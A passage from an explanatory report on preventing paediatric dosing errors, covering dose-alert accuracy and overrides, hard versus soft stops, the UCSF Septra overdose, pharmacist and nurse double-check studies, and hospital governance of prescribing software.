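Many false alarms come from the stored limits. Hospitals usually buy dosing rules from a vendor. *Evaluating the accuracy of electronic pediatric drug dosing rules* (Kirkendall, Spooner and Logan, 2014) compared 750 of these rules with standard clinical references and found that only 55.1% were accurate. The rules covered 30 medicines, five age ranges from newborns to teenagers, and the five dose and frequency figures that Kirkendall's earlier thesis describes. Rules on how often to give a drug were more reliable than rules on how much to give.

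The whole database could be more accurate than this sample, because the researchers did not choose the medicines at random. Kirkendall explains that they took the medicines prescribed most often at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, those that triggered the most alerts, and those whose alerts doctors overrode most often. The last two groups were likely to have bad rules. Among the most frequent triggers were eye drops and silver nitrate sticks, for which a dose per kilogram has little meaning.

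An inaccurate rule may set the maximum dose too low, which interrupts doctors who have ordered a normal dose, or too high, which lets an overdose through. The 55.1% figure does not separate these errors, so we can't tell from it how many of the faulty rules were dangerous and how many were only annoying.

### Overrides and alert fatigue

Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode 82% to 97% of dose alerts. Reviewers judged 44% to 89% of those overrides appropriate. The two children's hospitals in the review contributed data only on drug interactions, so the figures for dose alerts may not apply to children.

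The highest and lowest rates of appropriate overrides both come from intensive care studies led by Wong, over nearly the same months of 2016 and 2017. In one, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts and reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate, so about 10% of all alerts were wrongly dismissed. In the other, doctors overrode 96.8% and reviewers judged 43.9% of the overrides appropriate, so 54% of all alerts were wrongly dismissed. The studies may have covered different kinds of dose alert, but such a large gap also suggests that the rate depends heavily on the criteria reviewers use to judge an override appropriate.

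An override does not always mean the doctor ignored the warning. One of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding a dose alert was that they would adjust the dose as recommended. Others were that the benefit outweighed the risk, that the patient had tolerated the drug before, or that the warning was inaccurate.

Some overrides lead to harm. Poly and colleagues report that, in the study with the 93% override rate, adverse drug events were more common after inappropriate overrides. PSNet, AHRQ's patient-safety site, summarises another study in which researchers reviewed antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts. In many cases an overdose had reached the patient and caused symptoms. The researchers used the data to remove some useless alerts.

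Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, define alert fatigue as a loss of responsiveness when alerts are too numerous, not specific enough or badly timed. Doctors who see many irrelevant warnings gradually start dismissing them without thinking. This habit is reasonable when nine warnings in ten are wrong, but it also leads doctors to dismiss the correct ones.

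The best evidence from children comes from Cincinnati. In *Analysis Of Electronic Medication Orders With Large Overdoses*, Kirkendall, Kouril and colleagues (2014) analysed all 5.4 million medication orders over two years. About 8% triggered a visible alert, and a quarter of those concerned overdoses, or roughly 150 orders a day. Prescribers took corrective action after only 4% to 10% of alerts.

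Doctors responded even less often to alerts about larger overdoses. Many of the largest may not have been real attempts to give that much drug. The researchers traced overdoses above 10,000% to eight kinds of cause, each of which could be fixed by changing the system's design. Doctors who have repeatedly seen absurd warnings about normal orders may learn to distrust the most alarming ones. If so, fixing the causes of the absurd warnings would make a warning about a real tenfold overdose more credible.

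Experience also seems to affect how doctors respond to alerts. In Cincinnati, trainees acted on them more often than senior colleagues did. *Response to Medication Dosing Alerts for Pediatric Inpatients* (2017) covers 18,163 orders and 1,024 dosing alerts from 2008 at the Hospital for Special Surgery. Prescribers with paediatric training ignored more alerts and cancelled fewer orders than other prescribers, though both groups changed doses about equally often. Those with paediatric training may have been better at recognising false alarms or simply more confident. The study did not establish which of the ignored alerts were correct.

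### Soft stops, hard stops and retyping

A hard stop prevents prescribers from dismissing a warning by habit. Balasuriya, Vyles and colleagues (2017), in *Computerized dose range checking using hard and soft stop alerts*, studied two children's intensive care units before and after they introduced new dose limits. All the alerts were soft stops before the change, while afterwards 68% were soft and 32% were hard.

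| Response | Old soft stops (30) | New soft stops (283) | New hard stops (about 136) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor reduced the dose | 10% | 24.7% | 28.7% |
| Doctor cancelled the order | 0% | 9.5% | 64% |
| Order went through unchanged | 90% | 65.7% | 7.4% |

After a new soft stop, 66% of orders went through unmodified, compared with 7% after a hard stop. Nearly all of this difference came from cancelled orders, as doctors reduced about the same share of doses in both cases. Some doctors may have started again with the right dose after cancelling, but a child could also have waited for a drug or gone without it.

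The comparison of soft and hard stops was not randomised. If the units reserved hard stops for the most extreme doses, doctors would have had better reasons to change those orders whatever the type of alert. The comparison with the old system was before-and-after and relied on only 30 earlier alerts. The improvement in soft stops may reflect better limits, since Balasuriya and colleagues describe the earlier alerts as often clinically irrelevant.

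The new limits also interrupted doctors more often, raising the alert rate from 0.3% to 3.4%. If those rates are shares of orders, doctors changed or cancelled about 18 orders in every 1,000 after an alert, up from 0.3 in every 1,000. Orders that went through unchanged after an alert also rose, from about 3 in every 1,000 to 16. The study measured these responses but not harm, so it cannot show whether fewer children were injured.

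Duke chose a safeguard between a soft and a hard stop. If a doctor enters a dose outside the limits of every rule for that drug, the doctor must type the same figure again. Ferranti and colleagues preferred this to asking for a reason, because a doctor can have a good reason for exceeding the usual dose and still mistype the figure.

Retyping works best when the number on the screen differs from the one the doctor intended. In the dalteparin case, the doctor would probably have typed 1500 the second time, and the mismatch would have exposed the error. Retyping won't catch the error if the doctor has miscalculated the dose and believes it is correct.

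Duke's limit is also loose because it depends on the largest dose allowed for any child. If the software compares total doses, prescribers could order up to 2 g of ampicillin without having to retype the order. A 3 kg newborn with meningitis who should get 300 mg could then be prescribed 1,500 mg, five times the correct dose.

Duke did measure harm, but only through voluntary staff reports. After the whole system was introduced, reported adverse drug events fell from 3.8 to 2.2 per 1,000 patient-days in children's intensive care and from 1.6 to 0.9 in newborn intensive care. Staff may have become more or less willing to report events, and nobody separated the effect of retyping from the effects of the dose suggestions, weight checks and the rest of the software.

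### The San Francisco overdose

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease came into UCSF's children's hospital for a colonoscopy. He was supposed to get one tablet of Septra that evening but received about 39. Robert Wachter, who led hospital medicine at UCSF, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* and confirmed both figures in an interview published by UCSF (2015).

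The error began when a pharmacist asked the doctor to change her original order to a dose of 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age* (Salber, 2015), a review of the book, explains that the software defaulted to the unit last used. The original order had been in mg/kg, so when the doctor typed 160, she ordered 160 mg for every kilogram of the boy's weight.

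The arithmetic is consistent. Salber gives the number of tablets as 38½, which at 160 mg each contain 6,160 mg. Dividing that by 160 mg/kg gives a weight of 38.5 kg, which is plausible for a 16-year-old with a serious chronic illness. The overdose was therefore 38.5 times the intended dose, and accounts that mention 39 tablets have rounded up. UCSF's dosing table also supports one tablet as the right dose. For a mild to moderate infection, it gives 5 mg/kg, or 192.5 mg at that weight, but caps the dose at 160 mg.

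Unlike the common slips, confusing mg with mg/kg multiplies the dose by the child's weight in kilograms, so a 3 kg baby would get three times the intended dose and a 50 kg teenager would get fifty times.

The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that the system flagged the dose at each step and that each time someone decided to keep it. The incorrect order then went to a robot, which packed the tablets as ordered. According to an extract on Nicholas Carr's blog, Rough Type, a UCSF pharmacist told Wachter that the hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work because the machine was so accurate.

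The nurse thought the dose was large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016). A barcode scan compares the drug with the order, so it could only confirm that she had what the doctor had ordered. The boy took the tablets, later felt anxious, confused and numb, and had a seizure, but he recovered.

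The system had no hard stop for this dose. According to an extract from Wachter's account on the blog Slackfeed (2015), UCSF had decided not to block doses above the published maximum because it treated many patients with rare diseases, some on research protocols, and expected most such "overdoses" to be acceptable. Hundreds of hard stops would also have meant many calls from frustrated doctors asking pharmacists to lift them.

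That is a good reason not to block every dose just above the maximum, but it is weak for a dose this large. UCSF's table allows at most 320 mg by mouth, even for a severe infection, and this order was for 6,160 mg, 19 times as much. A hard stop at ten times the highest listed dose would have blocked this order without affecting any dose in the table.

Making the doctor retype the dose would probably not have caught the mistake, because she meant to type 160 and would have typed it again. Requiring her to enter the total in milligrams, or the number of tablets, would more likely have exposed it.

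### Choosing the threshold

A limit close to the recommended range catches more errors but interrupts more correct orders. A much wider limit produces few false alarms and still catches many tenfold overdoses, which are the errors that most need blocking. A hospital can use both, with a soft stop at the narrow limit and a hard stop at the wide one.

Suppose one of the 10,000 orders in the earlier example contains a tenfold overdose. The narrow limit produces 443 warnings, and the one for the overdose looks like all the others. A hard stop with a specificity of 99.98% would wrongly block only two orders. If it also caught the overdose, one of its three blocks would be correct, and doctors would have much more reason to take a block seriously.

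But a wide limit doesn't catch every tenfold overdose. Suppose a hard stop applies at T times the top of the recommended range. A dose ten times too large exceeds that point only if:

intended dose > (T ÷ 10) × top of the range

With a hard stop at five times the top of the range, the software catches a tenfold overdose only when the intended dose was more than half of the maximum. It would catch one for paracetamol at 15 mg/kg, which is already the single-dose limit. It would miss one for a newborn who should get morphine at 5 micrograms/kg an hour and gets 50, because that rate is only 25% above the top of the recommended range. To catch that error, the software would have to use a narrower range for the baby's condition or compare the new rate with the previous one.

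A hard stop at five times the maximum would also miss smaller errors, such as mistaking pounds for kilograms or giving the full daily amount at each dose. The narrower soft stop is needed to catch those errors, and a minimum dose limit is needed to catch underdoses.

The best threshold also depends on the drug. The Canadian intensive care panel treated heparin and ampicillin very differently, and applying the same percentage to both would make the heparin limit too loose or the ampicillin limit too strict. The harm from a false block varies too, because a delay of a few minutes may be harmless for a routine antibiotic but dangerous for a drug needed during a cardiac arrest.

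A single hospital would struggle to test new dose limits by counting errors. If tenfold overdoses occur in one order in 10,000, a trial would need about 470,000 orders in each group to show that a new limit had halved them. A much quicker test is to run the proposed limits on past orders and count how many correct ones they would have blocked. Kirkendall and Kouril's team in Cincinnati used a related method, combining two years of orders with a test copy of the records system to work out why very large overdoses occurred.

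### Learned and patient-specific alerts

Patient-specific alerts are meant to reduce false alarms by using more information about the patient. In *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, prescribers responded appropriately to dose alerts less often than to allergy alerts. The researchers suggest that the dose alerts were often irrelevant because the software left out factors such as weight, age and kidney function. Duke's rules, an early example of patient-specific alerts, let intensive care doctors use doses that would be dangerous on other wards, without raising the limits for everyone.

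Writing thousands of such rules takes a lot of work, and they still leave gaps. A learned alert uses a statistical model trained on past orders to estimate how unusual a dose is for a particular patient. In principle, it could flag 1 g of a drug for a 30 kg child with failing kidneys, even if that dose is routine for another child of the same weight. It could also flag a dose that is ten times yesterday's but still within the published range.

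The evidence for such alerts is still thin. In their 2026 review, Alruwaili and colleagues cite a study of several American hospitals in which alerts tailored to kidney function were associated with fewer inappropriate overrides. But most of the studies they found on AI alerts took place in a single hospital, and they call for randomised trials at several sites with adverse drug events as the main outcome. Their search ended in March 2024. They excluded children's dose calculators unless researchers had studied how people used them, so the review contains little about weight-based dosing.

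Training a model to hide the alerts that doctors usually override would quickly reduce interruptions. But in the hospital that Stultz and colleagues studied, the model would also learn to hide real warnings, because doctors there had overridden the alert for every dosing error that triggered one. Developers would need pharmacists or other reviewers to label which orders were actually wrong. With an error rate of 0.54%, they would have to review nearly 19,000 orders to find 100 errors.

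A model trained on what doctors usually prescribe has a similar weakness, because it can treat a common mistake as normal. It may also perform poorly for very premature babies and children with rare diseases, since it has few past orders for them to learn from. UCSF had rejected hard limits because of patients like these, whose correct doses can look like errors. A wrong weight causes the same problem for a learned alert as for a fixed limit, unless the model checks the weight against the child's age and earlier measurements.

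## Human review: pharmacists and second checks

When a doctor dismisses an alert, or the software never raises one, the child's safety depends on the pharmacist who reviews the order and the nurses who prepare and give the drug. They stop many errors. In the hospital that Stultz and colleagues studied, they stopped about 60% of the wrong doses ordered after an overridden alert.

Many children's hospitals put pharmacists on the wards and require two nurses to check each dose. There is fairly good evidence that pharmacists reduce errors, but the evidence for a second nurse is much weaker, partly because nurses often don't do the double-check the way the policy describes.

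### What each kind of review can find

A second nurse who checks a syringe against a wrong prescription will find that the two match, as they did for all five of Felicity's doses. Only a check of the prescription itself can catch this error. A pharmacist who verifies an order in the morning cannot catch a nurse's mistake in drawing up the volume that afternoon.

The table shows which review can find some common errors.

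| Error | Comparing the drug with the order | Recalculating the dose from the recorded weight | Comparing the recorded weight with the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial, or wrong volume in the syringe | Yes | No | No |
| Forgotten dilution | Only if the checker watches the mixing | No | No |
| Pump set to the wrong rate | Only at the pump | No | No |
| Misplaced decimal point in the order | No | Yes | No |
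| Weight in pounds entered as kilograms | No | No | Yes |

Neither an alert nor a reviewer's recalculation catches a wrong weight, because both use the same wrong figure. A pharmacist in a distant dispensary may have no other way to judge the child's weight, whereas a nurse can look at the child.

In *Independent Double Checks*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, tells the person doing the second check to compare the drug with the order, then ask whether the dose suits the patient's weight and whether the calculation is correct. But nurses often skip the calculation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of how closely nurses follow the rules for double-checking. In a British children's hospital, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but calculated the dose independently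 only 30% of the time. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation of giving an opioid, the typical participant completed one of the seven items in the double-check, and only 48% of participants checked the dose.

In practice, a double-check signature may mean only that two people read the same label, which can catch a wrong vial but not an error in the prescription.

### Pharmacists on the ward

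Half of the potentially harmful errors reported in *Prevention of pediatric medication errors by hospital pharmacists* arose when staff gave the drug, and reviewing orders cannot stop errors of this kind. A pharmacist based on the ward can also advise a doctor before the order is written and help a nurse who is unsure how to dilute a drug.

*Unit-based clinical pharmacists' prevention of serious medication errors in pediatric inpatients*, a 2008 study led by Rainu Kaushal, tested this arrangement on three children's wards in one hospital. The intensive care unit got a full-time pharmacist, while a general medical ward and a general surgical ward had one in the mornings only. Trained nurses reviewed orders, administration records and charts every day for six to eight weeks before the change and three months after it. Two doctors then rated each case independently. The study counted serious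 errors, meaning preventable injuries and potentially harmful errors that nobody caught in time.

In intensive care, serious errors fell from 29 to 6 per 1,000 patient-days, a drop of 79%. Rates did not fall on the medical and surgical wards, which started at 8 and 7 per 1,000.

Kaushal's team concluded that a part-time pharmacist was less effective than a full-time one. That is plausible, because a pharmacist who leaves at noon will not see an afternoon order until the next day, by which time the child may have had several doses. But the wards with part-time cover had far fewer serious errors to begin with, so the study cannot separate the effect of the pharmacist's hours from that of the type of ward.

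The general wards were probably too small to show a moderate benefit. By the sample-size formula for rare events, a study needs about 5,900 patient-days in each period to detect a fall from 8 to 4 per 1,000, and a full 20-bed ward provides about 1,800 in three months. The fall in intensive care was large enough to detect with much less data. The researchers also tracked similar units without a new pharmacist, which helps to rule out hospital-wide changes. But the result comes from one unit, and its baseline of 29 was measured over only a few weeks.

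### Pharmacists who write the orders

A pharmacist can also help write the prescription instead of reviewing it afterwards. *Partnered Pharmacist Medication Charting for Children and Young People* (Lloyd, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this at a Sydney children's hospital with electronic prescribing. The study included children who came in through the emergency department and already took at least one regular medicine.

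The study compared three consecutive years. In the first, doctors wrote the orders and a pharmacist took a full history of the child's medicines, typically about 27 hours after admission. In the second, an emergency pharmacist took the history within about three hours, but doctors still wrote the orders. In the third, the pharmacist and the doctor agreed on a plan, the pharmacist entered it and both signed.

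| Outcome | Usual care (126 children) | Early history (122) | Joint charting (103) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children with at least one error | 70.6% | 50.8% | 5.8% |
| Children with a high-risk or extreme-risk error | 39.7% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Omitted drugs | 154 | 99 | 6 |
| Wrong doses | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Dosing weight entered before the first drug | 49.3% | 50.0% | 83.3% |

The share of children with an error was 65 percentage points lower with joint charting than with usual care (95% confidence interval 56 to 74). The early history also helped, but half of the children in that group still had an error. Giving doctors better information therefore reduced errors much less than having a pharmacist enter the orders.

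Most of these were not dosing errors. Under usual care, 154 of the 193 errors were drugs the child took at home that nobody had ordered in hospital. Only 16 were wrong doses, although one error in the study was a hundredfold overdose of tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. For weight-based dosing, the last row of the table may matter more than the headline result. Under usual care, half of the children had no dosing weight on record when they got their first drug, the same gap that disabled the dose calculator in Felicity's case. With joint charting, the figure was one in six. (The weight figures leave out cancer patients, who have separate dosing rules.)

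The size of the fall is partly due to how the researchers defined an error, which was any unexplained difference between the pharmacist's history and the hospital orders. In the third year, a pharmacist supplied both, so they were likely to agree even if the history was wrong. A pharmacist would also be more likely to note the reason for a deliberate change, which would keep the change out of the count.

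The design also leaves other explanations open. Lloyd and colleagues used past records and did not randomly assign children to groups. The hospital added pharmacy staff during the study. Only children whose medication history was taken by a pharmacist during working hours qualified, which left 351 children from more than 116,000 emergency visits. But the children in the joint-charting group took a median of six medicines at home, against three in the other groups, so their orders should have been harder to get right. Leaving out cancer patients barely changed the results.

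The study did not record whether anyone caught the errors before they reached a child, or whether any child was harmed. It also did not examine how later checks change when a pharmacist has written the order. The next reviewer may look less closely after seeing a pharmacist's name, as several nurses did after a pharmacist approved Felicity's dalteparin.

### Double-checks as nurses do them

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), a study led by Johanna Westbrook, examined how nurses checked and gave medication at the hospital in the Sydney prescribing trial while it was switching to electronic prescribing. Trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the drug charts.

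Hospital policy required an independent double-check for most drugs. The second nurse was supposed to check the order, the dose for the child's weight, the calculation and the prepared drug without hearing the first nurse's answers. A second check was optional for lower-risk products, such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics.

| | Mandatory double-check (3,563 doses) | Optional double-check (1,577 doses) |
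|---|---|---|
| Doses that two nurses checked | 3,332 (93.5%) | 416 (26%) |
| Independent checks among these | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double-check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Adjusted odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

Where double-checks were mandatory, only 1% of doses had an independent one. Another 92.5% had a primed check, in which the second nurse already knew something about what to expect. Two nurses usually took part, as required, but they almost never worked separately, although the policy clearly required this too and set out each nurse's role in a flow chart.

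These double-checks had no clear link with fewer errors. The true effect could range from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. This range is wide because nurses skipped or left unfinished only 231 of the mandatory checks, leaving few doses for comparison. The study also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because there were too few to analyse.

The high error rates include any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy on giving drugs. This definition also means the study tests checking (whether a drug is given as directed) rather than verification (whether the order is right). If a doctor ordered the wrong dose, a nurse who gave it as ordered would generally not have been counted as making an error, and a nurse who spotted the mistake would have received no credit.

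Optional double-checks were associated with 29% lower odds of an error. Most of the difference came from wrong doses, at 17 per 100 doses with a second check and 29 without. The check may have caused this, because a nurse who asks for help with a particular calculation gives her colleague a specific question to answer rather than a routine request for a signature.

But nurses chose which doses to double-check, and their choices could have produced the same pattern. They asked for a second check more often when they were not multitasking, which is also when they were less likely to make a mistake. Careful nurses may also ask for more checks and make fewer errors. Other choices would have hidden a benefit of double-checking, because nurses with under two years' experience asked more often, and any nurse is more likely to ask about a dose that seems difficult. The researchers adjusted for 13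 characteristics of the patients, nurses and setting, but they could not measure how confident a nurse felt about a dose.

Each double-check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 nursing hours a day, or nearly 17 eight-hour shifts. These figures exclude the time spent looking for a colleague.

### A randomised trial of independent checks

Because independent checks were so rare on the wards, Westbrook's team tested them in a simulation. The trial, published in March 2026, recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 two-hour sessions, two nurses prepared and gave sets of drugs in which the researchers had planted errors. Each pair used both single checks and independent double-checks, and the researchers randomised the order and the drug sets. The sessions covered 1,160 doses and gave the nurses 640 opportunities to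 detect an error. Across both methods, they detected 72.2%.

| Nurses | Detected by single check | Detected by independent double-check | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Less than 5 years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |
| 5 years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

Independent double-checking raised the error detection rate by 11% after adjustment, but only experienced nurses benefited. Among nurses working alone, the less experienced found more errors, perhaps because they relied less on habit.

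The trial found signs of social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), an opinion article, states that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. This must refer to each nurse's own performance, because pairs together found more errors than single nurses did.

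Double-checks added about five minutes to each set of drugs (95% interval 2.1 to 7.8). Most of the nurses said independent checks would not be feasible on a busy ward. The trial therefore shows how well such checks can detect errors when nurses have time set aside for them and a second nurse is always available. It did not measure harm to patients.

### Why two checks catch less than expected

If two nurses' checks were unrelated, the share of errors that both missed would be the product of the shares that each missed. A single nurse missed 33.7% of the planted errors in the trial, so:

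errors missed by both = 0.337 × 0.337 = 0.114

errors caught by at least one = 1 − 0.114 = 0.886

Two independent checks would therefore have caught about 88.6% of errors. Pairs of nurses actually caught 77.7%, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was only 81.9%. If the first nurse in a pair did as well as a nurse working alone, the second found only about a third of the errors the first had missed, instead of the two-thirds expected from independent checks.

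Some of this shortfall would arise even if the nurses never influenced each other, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose that a single nurse finds 99% of the easier half of the errors and 33.6% of the harder half, which averages 66.3%. A pair would find nearly all of the easier half but only 56% of the harder half, or 78% overall. In general:

average share missed by both = (average share missed by one)² + variance in difficulty

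The variance here measures how much the chance of missing an error differs between errors. The more it differs, the less a second check adds, because the second nurse mostly finds errors that the first also finds.

Some errors are much harder to catch than others. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, gave 43 pairs of American emergency and intensive care nurses a simulated adult patient with sepsis. With a single check, 54% caught a wrong vial but only 9% caught a wrong weight-based dose. With a double check, 100% caught the wrong vial and 33% caught the wrong dose.

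Shared blind spots are an extreme form of the same problem. ISMP distinguishes errors that originate with one person, such as a slip in multiplication, from those caused by the surroundings, such as a confusing label. A colleague checking the work is unlikely to make the same slip but may well misread the same label. When two nurses take a child's weight from the same wrong record, neither can find the error by calculation, and a third or fourth nurse using that record would not help.

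The remaining explanation is that nurses rely on their partners, and the trial suggests that this matters mainly for less experienced nurses. If experienced nurses each caught 63.2% of errors independently, two of them would catch 86.5%. Pairs caught 82.5%, with a confidence interval that just includes 86.5%. Two independent checks by less experienced nurses would catch 92.7%, but pairs caught 67.0%, less than one such nurse found alone. The gap is six times as large for less experienced nurses, which is hard to explain by some errors being harder to spot than others. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because the groups were not large and the calculation assumes that both nurses in a pair are equally experienced.

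Pairs sometimes match or beat the detection rate expected from two independent checks. In the sepsis simulation, a single check caught one error 9% of the time and the other 54%. Two independent checks would be expected to catch them 17% and 79% of the time, and the pairs did better on both. In a small simulation at a British children's hospital, single nurses found 64% of planted problems and pairs found 88%, almost exactly the 87% expected. These studies had few participants, so chance could account for much of the difference. Two people who discuss a puzzling dose may also sometimes work out what neither would have seen alone. Independent checking protects against copying a colleague's mistake, but it may work best if the nurses compare and discuss their answers afterwards.

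### Mandatory checks for selected drugs

The wider literature does not settle whether hospitals should keep mandatory double-checks. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a 2020 review of 13 studies of adults and children, found too little evidence that they reduce errors, and none of the studies looked at harm. Of the three good studies, one linked double-checks to fewer errors, one found no link and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argues that both good studies of effectiveness, including the sepsis simulation, favoured double-checks. The simulation's detection rates support this argument, but it tested only one adult case.

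ISMP supports double-checks only for selected drugs and tasks, such as opioids, insulin, heparin and intravenous chemotherapy, and advises against requiring them for all children. However, *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts and found that 78% required a double-check of every medicine for children.

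A rough calculation supports the selective approach. Suppose a second check takes 6.4 minutes and catches 11 more of every 100 errors, as independent pairs did in the trial. If a serious error occurs in one of every 200 doses, checking 1,000 doses would take 107 hours and catch about 0.6 more of the five errors, or one for every 190 hours. If a serious error occurs in one of every 50 doses, each extra error caught would take about 47 hours. That time is easier to justify for heparin, where the error might cause a brain bleed, than for a drug with a wide safety margin.

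ISMP's estimate is far more optimistic. ISMP cites studies of pharmacy work, such as checking dispensed drugs, in which double-checks caught 95% of errors, enough to cut an error rate from 10% to 0.5%. In the nursing simulations it lists, double-checks caught between 15% and 100% of errors, depending on the error and on the instructions the nurses had.

Westbrook would go further and let nurses decide when they need a second check. She argues that mandatory checks interrupt other work and delay pain relief and antibiotics. She cites a 2024 study by Leah Konwinski and colleagues, in which an American children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double-checks even for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and nearly 38,000 doses, reported errors, deaths and length of stay did not change significantly. This is useful evidence against a large benefit from mandatory checks, but staff reports miss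 most errors, and too many other things affect deaths in intensive care for an effect of checking to be detectable.

Leaving the decision to nurses is also a weakness in children's dosing because a nurse asks for help when a dose worries her, and a tenfold overdose for a small child can look normal. The optional checks in Sydney may have worked because nurses recognised which doses were difficult, but a wrong dose doesn't always seem difficult. A short list of drugs for which a second person must always recalculate the dose would cover the doses that are both dangerous and easy to mistake for normal ones. The trial suggests that the second person should be experienced.

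In *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) plan to make single checks the default in six clinical services at three English hospital trusts. Newly qualified and temporary nurses will be encouraged to use a "supported single check", in which one nurse prepares and checks the drug but briefly consults a colleague about a specific point, such as a complex calculation. This resembles the optional checks in Sydney. Cancer services will not take part because they have separate rules. The study is meant to prepare for a trial and has no randomised comparison group, so it should show whether the change is practical but not whether it is safe.

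### What a rule requiring human review must specify

A policy that only requires a second person to check the dose leaves out almost everything that determines whether the check works. Of the 82 policies that Halligan and colleagues examined, 63% required the check to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do this or why it mattered. When the researchers asked 48 medication safety officers whether practice matched policy, 4% answered "always" and 33% "some of the time".

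The rule should first specify who reviews. The reviewer needs the knowledge to recognise a wrong dose and the standing to stop it. In the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones, so a new nurse paired with the ward's most senior one may simply agree instead of checking the dose. For a complicated infusion, the right reviewer may be a pharmacist. The rule also has to cover nights and weekends, when that person may be absent.

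To verify a dose, the reviewer needs the order, the child's age and diagnosis, and a recent weight with its unit and date. The reviewer should not see the first person's answer until both have finished. One safety officer told Halligan and colleagues that nurses tend to ask "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?" When a computer proposes the dose, the reviewer should likewise finish calculating before seeing it, because people tend to accept the computer's suggestion instead of doing their own calculation (automation bias).

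The reviewer also needs a standard to check the dose against. The drug in the syringe should be checked against the prescription, and the prescription against a dosing reference or an agreed treatment plan. The rule can state how far a dose may differ from the standard before the reviewer must hold it and call the prescriber.

Specific instructions seem to help nurses catch errors. ISMP describes a simulation in which nurses with a general checklist detected 15% of wrong-patient errors, while those with a checklist telling them to verify the patient's identifiers detected 80%. In the English resuscitation simulations, where nurses had to remember the steps of the double-check, Appelbaum and colleagues found 29 errors that were already present when the nurses did the check and that still reached the mannequin. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error but missed it. In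 the other 15, the double-check did not cover that step. The researchers counted only errors that got through, so these figures do not give a detection rate.

Finally, the rule must allow enough time for the check. In a survey of British children's nurses that Zhao and colleagues cite, 85% named interruptions as a barrier to double-checking, 83% named staff shortages and workload, and 65% said that a second nurse was often unavailable. Similarly, a pharmacist who has to review 600 orders in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, which may be enough to read an order but not to look up the drug, find the child's weight and recalculate the dose. If a hospital cannot provide time to review every order fully, it has to decide which orders get a full review.

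Two signatures don't show whether the second person checked the dose independently, because both people also sign when the reviewer has seen the first answer before checking. If the system required reviewers to enter the dose they calculated before it showed them the ordered one, the hospital would have a record of whether someone had redone the calculation.

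## Governance: who sets, tests and answers for the safeguards

A rule for human review works only if somebody writes it, gives staff time to follow it and notices when they stray from it. Dose calculators and alerts need the same attention. Governance means deciding which software functions to switch on, setting dose limits, testing each change, training staff, logging incidents and overrides, and stopping a system that fails.

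The manufacturer controls the general design of a prescribing system, and each hospital controls local settings such as drug lists and dose limits. Two hospitals can therefore buy the same product and have very different protection. At the hospital where Felicity received tenfold doses of dalteparin, HSIB found weaknesses in nearly every part of governance.

| Task | What happened at Felicity's hospital |
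|---|---|
| Choosing functions | The hospital built ready-made orders instead of relying on the dose calculator, but dalteparin had none for children |
| Setting limits | Dalteparin had no dose limit |
| Testing changes | HSIB could not establish whether anyone formally assessed the risks before the children's ward started using the system |
| Training | Staff learned mostly on the job, and nobody tested their competence |
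| Logging problems | Staff noted problems in a paper log but could not recall any improvements, and HSIB could not obtain a copy |
| Stopping the system | The hospital later withdrew children's wards from the rollout and waited for a different system, though not as a direct result of the overdose |

Setting limits takes a lot of work. At another hospital HSIB visited, the dose-checking rules bought from an outside supplier covered only 30% of drugs and left out common ones such as paracetamol. The hospital's team wrote its own rules for the ten drugs its doctors prescribed most. This is a reasonable start, but choosing drugs by frequency can leave out less common ones that are much more dangerous in overdose, such as dalteparin.

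Default doses are another local choice. One hospital generally set them low, so that doctors had to raise them rather than lower them. A doctor who forgets to change a low default will prescribe too little, which can also do harm but is usually safer than a tenfold overdose.

### England's two safety standards

England has one safety standard for companies that make health software, DCB0129, and another for hospitals and other organisations that use it, DCB0160. Both require an organisation to identify how the software could harm patients, reduce those risks and appoint a clinical safety officer to oversee the process. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, a manufacturer that follows ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, must still follow DCB0129.

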